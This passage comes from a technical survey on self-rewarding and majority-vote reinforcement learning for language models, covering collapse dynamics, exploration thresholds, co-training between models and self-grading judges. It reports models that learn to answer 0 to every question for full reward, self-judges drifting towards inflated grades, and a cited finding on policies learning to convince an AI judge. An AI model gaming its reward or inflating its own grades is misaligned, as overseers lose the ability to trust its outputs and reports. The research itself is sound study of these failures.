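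The second assumption is too weak to support this conclusion. A probability that goes from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.475, halving its distance from 0.50 each time, keeps rising but never reaches 0.50. The stated rate applies to fully optimised rounds, and single updates can only be slower. The first assumption can also fail when the vote is close. With eight samples and the remaining answers scattered, the 35% answer gets more votes than the 40% answer about 36% of the time.

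### The rise and the fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on about 17,000 maths problems. On three maths competitions, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on true labels. They then varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples across the five rewards. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting, and a run combining the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data.

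Some models lasted much longer than others. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of rewards that matched the true ones fell almost to zero by step 200, but it stayed above 80% for a related model of the same size that had already been fine-tuned on worked solutions.

The small model was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its top answer without changing whether that answer was correct.

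Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found a similar rise and fall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two problem sets, majority-vote training reached about the same peak accuracy as training on true labels. On a third, harder set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training on true labels eventually reached, and then fell sharply. The reward and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped at the same point. From then on, the model answered almost every question with nearly random text followed by the same final answer.

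*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave the final answer 0 regardless of the question. On a problem about a sugar solution, its reasoning reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams, but it still answered 0 and received the full reward because all its other attempts also answered 0.

The sharpening theorem doesn't predict this outcome. If every question kept its original majority answer, accuracy would settle at that of the original vote. Accuracy can fall to almost nothing only if the majority answers change, which the theorem's first assumption rules out. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a policy that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward, and they suggest that this is easier to learn than solving difficult problems. The odds calculation doesn't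 account for this because it treats each question separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them.

### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

Shared weights also help explain the early gains. In *TTRL*, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on the MATH-500 test from 66.4% to 85.2%. It could not have improved the vote if training on each question affected only that question's answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the improvement by looking at whole batches.

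Each update sums the gradients from many questions. In one study's measurements, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's answers to that question. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless wrong votes on other questions push the weights in the same direction. If a hundred errors of equal size point in unrelated directions, their sum is about ten times as long as a single error, compared with a hundred times as long if they all point the same way.

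On five models, the expected majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the true-label update, within the margin of error. Wilson and colleagues then corrupted true labels, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the estimated cosine between the resulting update and the true-label update, where 1 means the same direction. Sampling error can push the estimates above 1.

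| Wrong labels | Random errors | Errors that follow the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors mostly make the update smaller. The length rule produces the same number of errors but eventually reverses the update.

He and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained the small model separately on six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. The model still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on.

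Answering 0 to every question is an extreme case of an error that all questions share, so the batch explanation is compatible with the later collapse. Wilson and colleagues did not observe that collapse because they analyzed only the first 20 steps. By step 20, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. The errors also accumulated across steps slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. As late as November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) noted that there was no formal framework for determining when majority-vote labels are reliable.

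### A proof that self-rewarding converges

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. Their reward is the policy's own log-probability for the whole response:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y|x)$$

Substituting this into the closed form, with the current policy as the reference, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If three responses start with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, after three rounds these become 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02. Exact updates never change the order, so the response that starts as the most likely stays the most likely.

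This reward can favour a different answer than majority voting does. Suppose one wrong solution has probability 0.10, and twenty differently worded correct solutions have probability 0.03 each. The correct answer wins the vote with a 60% share, but the wrong solution gets the highest log-probability.

Fu and colleagues study what happens when the policy learns from only n sampled pairs of responses per round. Their central quantity is the *condition number*, the average over prompts of the inverse probability of the policy's most likely response y\*:

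$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\,|\,x)}\right]$$

κ is 1 for a policy that always gives the same response to a given prompt, and 2 if the top response has probability 0.5 on every prompt. It can be very large for long responses. If the top response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, κ is about 38,000.

Their first theorem shows how badly a single round can go. For some hard problem, and for any algorithm of this kind,

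$$\Pr_x\left[\pi_1(y_1^*|x) \le \tfrac12\right] \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Here |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and ≳ hides logarithmic factors. When κ₀ log|Π| is about as large as n, a single round leaves a substantial share of prompts with no response above half the probability.

The second theorem covers T rounds:

$$\Pr_x\left[\pi_T(y_T^*|x) \le 1-\delta\right] \lesssim \frac{B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}, \qquad B_T = c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

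Only the last term of B_T contains κ₀, and that term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor initialization.

The theorem assumes that the set of available policies includes the optimal one and that β is at most about 1/√n. It also relies on two constants, both of which must be positive. The minimum confidence c is the lowest probability that the policy gives its top response on any prompt in any round. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the next most likely one, over all prompts and rounds.

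These constants limit what the theorem shows. Since c includes the initial policy, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. The last term therefore never exceeds 1/√c, even after one round, and further rounds can at most halve the bound. If the top response starts at 1% on every prompt and c is 0.01, B_T begins at 20 and can't fall below 10. Measuring c from the first update onwards would remove this limit, but would assume part of the recovery that the theorem is supposed to prove.

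The margin γ is small when two responses are almost equally likely, as two wordings of the same solution can be. For example, probabilities of 0.0100 and 0.0099 give γ ≈ 0.01. With n = 10,000, the factor that multiplies B_T is then about 1/δ. This factor and B_T are both greater than 1, so the bound does not limit the failure rate.

Apart from these limits, the theorem is compatible with He and colleagues' findings because Fu and colleagues prove that the policy becomes consistent, while He and colleagues ask whether it becomes correct. In the theorem, failure means giving too little probability to the policy's own top response, whether or not that response is correct. A policy that always responds with 0 has κ = 1 and the highest possible reward, so it is a complete success by this definition, but He and colleagues would classify it as a collapse. In the proof, the policy overcomes its initial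 uncertainty. Under exact updates, the response that was most likely at the start remains the most likely.

### Taking the votes from a slower model

An outside check is the most direct way to correct wrong answers that get many votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a wrong answer gaining votes each round until a tool checks the answers. Without such a check, developers can still make the reward depend less on the policy.

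Shafayat and colleagues collected votes from the base model before training and used them as fixed labels. A policy that gives the same answer to every question then earns little reward, because the labels don't change with its answers. Training became much more stable, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary majority-vote training. They also delayed the collapse by training only on the one third of problems with the clearest majorities. Stopping early worked too, but required a small set of true labels.

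Fixed labels can't improve as the policy does. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, therefore take the votes from a slowly changing teacher. After each update, the teacher's weights become

$$\tilde\theta_k = \alpha\,\tilde\theta_{k-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_k$$

where θ_k are the policy's weights. The coefficient α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At the first value, half of the teacher's old weights remain after 69 updates, and at the second, after about 6,900. The teacher therefore follows the policy at first and is almost frozen by the end.

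The table compares accuracy on MATH-500 when the votes come from the policy itself, a frozen copy of the base model, or the slow teacher. DAPO-14k is the English part of the dataset on which He et al. and Shafayat et al. observed collapse.

| Model and training data | Policy's own votes | Frozen teacher | Slow teacher | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 79.8% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
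| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 46.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 78.6% | 78.0% | 80.6% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | 42.8% | 45.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% |

Updating the teacher added between 1.6 and 4.8 points compared with freezing it. Wilson and colleagues offer a possible reason. They found that labels from a frozen base model were nearly as accurate as those from the current policy but produced much less of the update that true labels would have.

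Because of the delay, a policy that starts answering 0 to everything gets no immediate reward for doing so. The teacher's votes have to change first, and they change slowly. The delay does not protect against errors that the base model already makes consistently, since the teacher starts with the same ones. It also makes the equilibrium in which the policy and teacher both always answer 0 harder to reach, but does not remove it.

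Zhang and colleagues also tried changing the question instead of the teacher. Another model rephrased each problem, and the current policy's votes on one version served as labels for the other. Training was stable on the MATH problems but still collapsed on DAPO-14k. Part of the benefit on MATH came from more varied data. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the method reached 81.2% on MATH-500, compared with 80.2% when the policy trained on both versions but labeled each version with its votes on that same version.

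### Exchanging votes between models

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models at once and rewards each for matching the other's majority answer. The models share no weights, and ideally they make different mistakes.

The paper analyses a single question, grouping all wrong answers together. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that models A and B answer correctly. With equal learning rates, no KL penalty and very small steps, the probabilities change as

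$$\dot p_A = q(p_A)\,\phi(p_B), \qquad \dot p_B = q(p_B)\,\phi(p_A)$$

The function q is positive between 0 and 1. The function φ is positive when its argument is above one half, because the other model's vote is then more likely right than wrong. Each model therefore moves in the direction set by the other.

At p_A = p_B = ½, the Jacobian has zeros on the diagonal and two equal positive entries off it, so one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, as in the runaway between answer length and a length bonus. The pair moves away from this point towards one of two stable outcomes. Both models end up right if p_A + p_B starts above 1, and both end up wrong if it starts below 1. A model that trains on its own votes must itself start above ½ to end up right.

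Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two models that have complementary strengths. On half of the questions, A starts with a 0.9 probability of answering correctly and B with 0.2, and on the other half the values swap. When each model trains alone, it ends up right on half of the questions. When they exchange votes, their starting probabilities sum to 1.1 on every question, so both end up right on all of them.

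The exchange can also do harm. If A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.3, A would reach the right answer alone, but together they both end up wrong. In this setup, the pair follows whichever model starts further from 0.5. If the starting probabilities were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, each model would end up right on half of the questions with or without the exchange. The exchange helps on average only if models tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

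Their experiments suggest that this condition often held. They paired Qwen and Llama models of about 3 billion and 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained them on the harder MATH problems. When the larger models were trained on their own votes instead, their accuracy collapsed late in the run, and both finished about 22 percentage points lower on MATH-500. In the main comparison, which added rephrased questions, the gaps on this test were only 2.0 and 4.6 points. The scores used there for models trained on their own votes probably come from before the collapse, so the exchange seems to improve stability more than peak accuracy.

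Yang and colleagues also varied how different the two models were. The table shows how often the pair's majority answers agreed at the end of training, averaged over four models.

| Source of the votes | Final agreement |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% |
| A second model from the same family | 79.8% |
| A model from a different family | 68.4% |
| A different family, with rephrased questions for one model | 60.4% |

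Average accuracy on seven tests of maths, code and science rose from 47.9% in the first row to 49.8% in the last. Across the twelve runs that exchanged votes, lower agreement correlated with larger gains (0.88). Training two models takes twice the compute, but that doesn't explain the difference. When both methods trained the same two models and combined the same number of answers at test time, the pairs that had exchanged votes still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher.

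The models in a pair become more alike as they train, and pairs from the same family soon agree on most questions. Once two models agree on every question, exchanging votes gives each model the same labels it would get from its own votes. If both models start with the same misconception, neither can correct the other.

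## Predicting collapse from exploration strength and the number of problems

Majority-vote training tends to collapse eventually, but how soon depends on the settings and the dataset. Two theories from late 2026 give numerical thresholds. One gives the amount of exploration needed to keep a policy from settling on a single answer to one problem. *Exploration* here means any term in the reward or loss that keeps probability spread over many answers. The other gives the number of problems a run can include before training on one problem starts to push the policy towards the same answer on others.

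### Three regimes for one problem

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, model a policy that chooses among n possible answers to one problem. An answer with probability p_i earns a reward of p_i, the chance that another sample agrees with it. The average reward is S, the sum of the squared probabilities. Exploration pulls every probability towards 1/n with strength c. The logits z_i, which are the scores that the policy converts into probabilities, then change as

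$$\dot z_i = p_i\,(p_i - S) + c\left(\tfrac{1}{n} - p_i\right)$$

If all answers are equally likely, both terms are zero. If one answer has a small extra probability f, the first term becomes about f/n and the second −cf, so f grows if c is below 1/n and shrinks if c is above it. The lower boundary is therefore c = 1/n, which is 0.10 for ten answers.

The upper boundary comes from policies with one leading answer. Let the leader have probability M and each of the others y = (1 − M)/(n − 1). Subtracting the equation for another answer from the leader's equation gives

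$$\dot z_{\text{lead}} - \dot z_{\text{other}} = (M-y)\left[\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M) - c\right]$$

The leading answer gains probability while the bracket is positive. The term n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M) is largest at M = ½, where it equals n/(4(n − 1)), or 0.28 for ten answers. If c is above this value, the leading answer always loses probability, and the policy becomes uniform. If c is below the lower boundary, almost every starting policy collapses onto the answer that was most likely at the start.

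Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on the starting point. With ten answers and c = 0.2, the bracket is positive when M is between 24% and 76%. A leader that starts at 20% fades, while one that starts at 30% climbs to 76% and stays there. The table shows that preventing collapse takes less exploration early in training.

| Leader's initial share, ten answers | Exploration needed to stop it taking over |
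|---|---|
| Just above 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.23 |
| 50% or more | 0.28 |

This kind of exploration prevents collapse only by making the policy uniform, which leaves it with no preferred answer. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order by probability. For one answer to overtake another, their probabilities would first have to be equal, and from then on they would stay equal. Such exploration can therefore keep a correct answer among the samples, but it can't correct a wrong majority.

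The boundaries also depend on the reward. For a majority vote over 16 samples with ten possible answers, they are 0.36 and 0.77 when the policy favours one answer and gives the other nine equal probability. The KL coefficient of 0.001 used in *TTRL* is far below both, although the comparison is rough because a KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference policy rather than the uniform one.

Raising the sampling temperature doesn't count as exploration in this theory, because it changes only the speed of training. In one simulated example, doubling the temperature cut the time to collapse from 950 steps to 100. This is consistent with the tuning experiments of He and colleagues, in which nearly every setting affected only the timing of the collapse.

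### Adding a bonus before or after GRPO's division

Cooper uses GRPO, in which answer i's advantage A_i is its reward R_i minus the mean reward of its group of G answers, divided by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two popular variants. Dr. GRPO omits the division by σ, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update.

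An exploration bonus can be added to R_i before the division or to A_i after it. Hwang and Hwang calculate the difference for a bonus of c log(G/N), where N is the number of samples in the group that gave the same answer, so rarer answers get larger bonuses.

Near collapse, most groups are unanimous and produce no update. The groups that matter usually contain G − 1 copies of the leading answer and one dissenting answer. With the bonus included in the reward, each copy of the leader earns 1 + c log(G/(G − 1)), and the dissenter earns c log G. The dissenter earns more when

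$$c > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

For G = 16 this threshold is 0.37. Dividing both rewards by the same σ doesn't change which is higher, so the threshold near collapse is the same with or without the division.

If the bonus is added after the division by σ, only the vote's reward is divided. In a group with 15 matching answers and one different answer, σ is 0.24, so the division makes the vote's reward 4.1 times as strong and raises the threshold to 1.53. The threshold is lower for a policy that has not yet collapsed, because σ is larger when the samples disagree more.

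| Samples per problem | Bonus before the division | Bonus after it, policy still spread over ten answers | Bonus after it, policy already collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 1.07 | 1.53 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.95 |

When a policy is still spread out, adding the bonus after the division instead of before it multiplies the required coefficient by about three with ten possible answers, and by 2.3 to 2.7 with free-form answers. A developer who copies a coefficient from another implementation without checking where each implementation adds the bonus could easily end up below the threshold.

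*ExTra* (2026) recommends adding a novelty bonus after dividing by σ, so that the bonus keeps a fixed size in the advantage and doesn't alter σ. But ExTra uses verified rewards and gives the bonus only to correct solutions, so the bonus doesn't have to counteract a self-confirming vote.

Putting the bonus inside the reward doesn't fully protect a run from the effects of the division either. Hwang and Hwang's general result that the boundaries don't move relies on approximating each group's σ with a typical value for the policy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates equilibria for a different diversity bonus. In one case, the division lowered the best answer's equilibrium share from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.695.

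### Testing the exploration thresholds

Hwang and Hwang tested the theory in three settings. The simplest used a small network that chose among 256 ordered actions, with exploration that spread probability to neighbouring actions. They calculated boundaries of 0.143 and 0.283 for this case. In the experiment, policies that started spread out stayed spread out at 0.16 and above with one optimiser, and at 0.20 and above with the other. Collapsed policies spread out again at 0.28 and above with both.

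When exploration was part of the loss, changing the learning rate by up to a factor of ten changed the collapse threshold by at most 9%. The threshold rose in proportion to the learning rate when a separate update applied the same smoothing. An exploration coefficient is therefore easier to reuse at a different learning rate if exploration goes through the same optimiser as the reward.

In the second setting, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. With the agreement reward and 16 samples, the predicted upper boundary for c was 0.243. In all four seeds, the collapsed model recovered at that value or within one evaluation of it as Hwang and Hwang slowly raised c. They then tested the rare-answer bonus with groups of 8 to 64 samples. Every run that started spread out collapsed at 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none collapsed at about 1.2 times the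 threshold.

In the most realistic test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote full solutions to 128 MATH-500 problems. Hwang and Hwang chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. With eight samples per problem, the predicted threshold for a bonus before the division was 0.51, and the measured threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6. For a bonus after the division, the predicted threshold was 1.38, and the measured threshold was between 1.2 and 1.8.

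At c = 0.6, the outcome depended on whether the bonus came before or after the division. After 200 steps, at most 2% of the counted problems had collapsed with the bonus before the division, compared with 62% to 77% with it after and 66% to 79% with no bonus.

Preventing collapse did not make the model more accurate overall. The table compares the model before training with models trained without a bonus and models trained with a bonus before the division. *Pass@1* is the accuracy of a single sampled answer, and *pass@32* is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32. The last column shows the accuracy when a separate reward model picked one of 32 answers.

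| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Accuracy of the picked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Trained without a bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Trained with the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept many more correct answers among the samples, but it removed nearly all of the gain in pass@1. That gain came from concentrating on the majority answer, which the bonus discourages. The selected answers were most accurate when sampled from the untrained model, so on these problems a team with a good selector would have done better to skip the training. The result might differ on problems where the majority answer is more often right.

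Pass@1 can also hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked each problem during majority-vote training. For one model, accuracy fell irreversibly on 54% of the MATH-500 problems, while pass@1 stayed level or rose slightly. No selector can recover a correct answer once it has disappeared from the samples.

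In the single-letter test, most of the 64 questions settled on the same letter, and some collapsed questions later switched to a different one. A theory of one problem can't explain these results. If each question had trained separately, its leading letter could not have changed. The questions influenced each other through the model's shared weights.

### Why more problems can make a run less stable

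He et al. found that whether training collapses depends on the number of training problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on subsets of 32 to 16,384 maths problems, for 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more the vote reward kept rising while the true reward fell. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three seeds, training never collapsed on 32 problems and always collapsed on 512.

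Their explanation is that a model trained on a small set memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, about half the value with 512 problems. The explanation fits the results but doesn't predict where the limit lies.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives a limit from a model of many problems that share a parameter. The derivation starts with one problem that has two possible answers, + and −. The policy gives + with probability p, whose logit is z = log(p/(1 − p)). Each update applies the majority-vote reward to three sampled answers.

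A rewarded + raises z in proportion to 1 − p, and a rewarded − lowers it in proportion to p. The groups that split two to one cancel on average, which leaves the unanimous groups:

$$F(z) = p^3(1-p) - (1-p)^3p = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

F is the *drift*, the average change in z per update before multiplying by the learning rate. It is positive when + leads and negative when − leads, so the leading answer gains. With GRPO's advantages, the unanimous groups contribute nothing and the split groups no longer cancel, but the drift changes only by a constant factor of √2.

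For a problem that leans towards +, the drift is zero at p = 0.5, peaks at 0.096 when p = 0.79 (z = 1.317), and returns to zero as p approaches 1.

Now let N problems share a parameter v, so that problem i has the logit z_i = u_i + λv. The parameter u_i is specific to problem i, and the *coupling* λ is how strongly v affects every answer. In a language model, v could represent a general preference for a certain number, such as the 0 that the model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gave for every question.

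With learning rate η, the logits change on average as

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

The first term is the effect of training on problem i, which gets only 1/N of the updates. The second term uses ⟨F⟩, the average drift over all problems, because every problem's updates move v.

### A race between separate answers and a shared one

Suppose half of the problems lean towards + with logit a, and half lean towards − with logit −a. Their drifts cancel, so v stays still. Then sampling noise shifts every logit towards + by a small amount w. The policy becomes more certain on the + problems and less certain on the − problems.

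If a is below 1.317, greater certainty strengthens the drift. The + problems now push v harder than the − problems do, and ⟨F⟩ is approximately F′(a)w, which increases the shift. If a is above 1.317, greater certainty weakens the drift, and the shift decays. The unstable window therefore covers problems whose leading answer has a probability between 50% and 79%.

Training on each problem separately moves it out of this window, so the two processes race. The shift grows at the rate ηλ²F′(a), while a itself rises at the rate (η/N)F(a). Dividing the first rate by the second gives

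$$\frac{d\ln w}{da} = \lambda^2N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}$$

Integrating from the starting logit a₀ to the edge of the window gives the *amplification*, the logarithm of the factor by which the shift grows:

$$\Lambda = \lambda^2N\,\ln\frac{0.096}{F(a_0)}$$

With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the updates and so leaves the window more slowly, but the shared shift grows at the same speed. If the shift becomes large enough to flip the problems that lean the other way, every problem ends up with the same answer.

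In simulations with random sampling, Ding found that this happens when the amplification reaches about 2.6, which corresponds to a 13-fold increase in the shift. For a starting logit of 0.5, the leading answer has a probability of 62%, F is 0.0576, and the logarithm in the formula is 0.514. With a coupling of 0.1, the critical number of problems is

$$N_c = \frac{2.6}{0.1^2 \times 0.514} \approx 506$$

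The fitted value in the simulations was 536. Because the constant 2.6 also comes from simulations, one match is weak evidence. The table shows tests of the same constant at other settings.

| Starting logit | Leading answer's probability | Coupling | N_c from the formula | N_c in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 54% | 0.1 | 158 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.1 | 506 | 536 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.1 | 10,100 | 8,740 |
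| 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 | 126 | 100 |

The formula's prediction is within about 30% of the simulated value in each row, although the values span an almost 90-fold range. Other settings matter less. A 16-fold increase in batch size slightly more than doubled the critical number, and sampling 16 answers per problem instead of three roughly tripled it. When every problem started outside the unstable window, no answer flipped, even if training lasted ten times as long.

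### Comparing the theory with language models

The prediction of about 506 falls between He and colleagues' largest stable set, 128, and their smallest unstable one, 512. This isn't a quantitative match, because Ding chose the coupling and the starting logit for the simulations and did not measure either in a pretrained language model. Doubling the coupling would lower the prediction to about 126, below the stable set of 128. In one simulated comparison, switching from plain gradient descent to Adam, a more common optimiser, raised the critical number about ninefold.

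The theory does explain the direction of the effect, which theories of a single problem can't. It also fits He and colleagues' observation that base models, whose outputs are initially more varied, collapse sooner than fine-tuned versions of the same models. More of a base model's problems would start inside the unstable window.

A small training set prevents the collapse onto a shared answer, but the model can still settle on a different wrong answer for each problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes this kind of failure with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME25, a 30-problem competition. The majority votes were almost all wrong throughout training, the model's answers became nearly unanimous, and its accuracy fell to zero. When He and colleagues trained on 32 problems where the majority vote was mostly wrong, the votes on those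 problems stayed wrong, but accuracy on two other competitions improved.

The finding about dataset size may also not hold for other kinds of judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained policies against an AI judge and found that using only 20% of the data made the training reward rise faster. The paper concludes that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve maths problems. If so, a few problems with exploitable grading could teach a policy a trick that works on many others.

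### Predicting collapse in a small Transformer

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with labels, the network's accuracy was between 82% and 92%. Ding then trained it on majority votes alone, in 924 runs that varied the starting model, temperature and training-set size.

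Collapse became more common as the training set grew. For one starting model, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more. Ding also built a version of the network that subtracts its output for the same digits with the two halves swapped, which cancels any shift common to all inputs. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed, but 335 of 336 did when Ding added a strong shared bias to it.

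The result without the bias partly follows from the network's design, since without it the network can't give the same answer to an input and its swapped version. The runs with a weaker bias are more informative, because the network could give one answer to everything but did so in only 79% of them. Collapse therefore depended on how strong the shared direction was, as the theory predicts.

In a real network, training on one problem can also make the policy more confident in its existing answers to others. This second kind of coupling is protective because it moves all the problems out of the unstable window sooner. If its strength is μ², the amplification becomes

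$$\Lambda = \frac{\lambda^2N}{1+\mu^2N}\,\ln\frac{0.096}{F(a_0)}$$

The amplification levels off as the number of problems N grows. For a starting logit of 0.5, protective coupling about a fifth as strong as the shared coupling λ² keeps it below 2.6 for any N.

Ding measured both couplings and the starting logits before the label-free training began, and used them in the simulation to predict each run's risk of collapse. When a run that collapsed was compared with one that didn't, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk 87% of the time. But much of this accuracy came from correctly assigning low risk to the networks with no shared direction.

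The probabilities were poorly calibrated. The average predicted risk was 46%, while 71% of the runs collapsed. For 71% of the 154 combinations of network and training-set size, the prediction and the outcome fell on the same side of 50%. Always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. One network had a predicted amplification that rounded to 0.000, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

Almost all the errors understated the risk, partly because the couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within one pass through the data. The couplings changed much less in the ordinary networks, so their unexpected collapses need another explanation. Ding suggests other shared directions in the weights, and chance imbalances between + and − in small training sets. On this evidence, measuring the initial network can help identify the riskiest of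 several planned runs, but it can't show that a particular run is safe.

Ding also tried a remedy that acts on all the problems together, a bonus for keeping + and − equally common in each batch. Unlike Hwang and Hwang's bonuses, which hold the policy back on every problem where it is becoming confident, this one has no effect while the batch is balanced, so the policy can still settle on different answers to different problems. The theory predicts that a bonus weight above ½ always stops the shared shift.

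In the Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of the 24 runs with a bonus weight of ½ or more did. Accuracy still fell to about chance. The bonus blocked the shift towards a single answer, but the network instead learned a rule that gave + and − about equally often and was unrelated to the sums.

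## Letting a model grade its own answers in words

Essays and advice have no short final answer to vote on, so developers often ask a language model to grade them against written criteria. When the policy does this grading itself, training it on its answers also changes the judge.

### From a fixed AI judge to one that learns

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaced many human comparisons with a language model's. The model criticised and revised answers according to a written list of principles, and also compared pairs of answers. A reward model learned from these comparisons and, as Yuan and colleagues point out, stayed fixed while the policy trained against it.

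In their own self-rewarding system, the judge changed during the two rounds of training that followed the human examples. Those rounds contained no grading examples, so the judge changed only because it shared weights with the policy.

| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the human examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
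| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows grading instructions better. But they tested grading on answers that people had written, so the test doesn't show how well the model graded its own, much longer answers. Length may also explain part of the higher win rate, because GPT-4 decided the wins and model judges tend to favour long answers. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths with checkable results, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Another model, Claude 2, compared checkpoints to decide when each round should stop, so the process also relied on an outside judge.

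### Training the judging as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training data for the judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each answer 11 times. The model then acts as a meta-judge for the answer whose grades vary most, comparing pairs of its own gradings and picking the one it judges more accurate. It trains on the preferred answers and the preferred gradings together. To keep answers from getting longer, the method chooses the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the preferred one.

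The table compares this method with self-rewarding under a similar length rule. Win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo and corrected for length. Agreement is measured against GPT-4's choices on 170 pairs of answers.

| Round | Win rate, answers only | Win rate, judging trained too | Agreement, answers only | Agreement, judging trained too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 52.7% | 55.1% |
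| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 55.7% | 58.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 53.0% | 57.4% |

The policy improved more when the judging was trained too, but the evidence that the judging improved is weak. The original Llama model already agreed with GPT-4 on 56.0% of the pairs, and with only 170 pairs, each agreement rate has a margin of error of up to about seven percentage points.

The meta-judge also quickly became biased towards higher grades. When two grades differed, it chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The same weights served as both judge and meta-judge, so the judge's higher grades and the meta-judge's preference for them could reinforce each other, much as answer length and a length bonus did in the earlier runaway. The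 meta-judge also came to favour whichever grading it read first. Rounds 3 and 4 trained the model only on answering.

In Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2, the model acts as its own judge, using written rubrics to compare its answers to open-ended requests. Throughout training, Moonshot updates the judge with outside labels from tasks with checkable answers, hoping that the accuracy it learns there carries over to open-ended requests. However, those labels would not reveal a bias that affected only essays.

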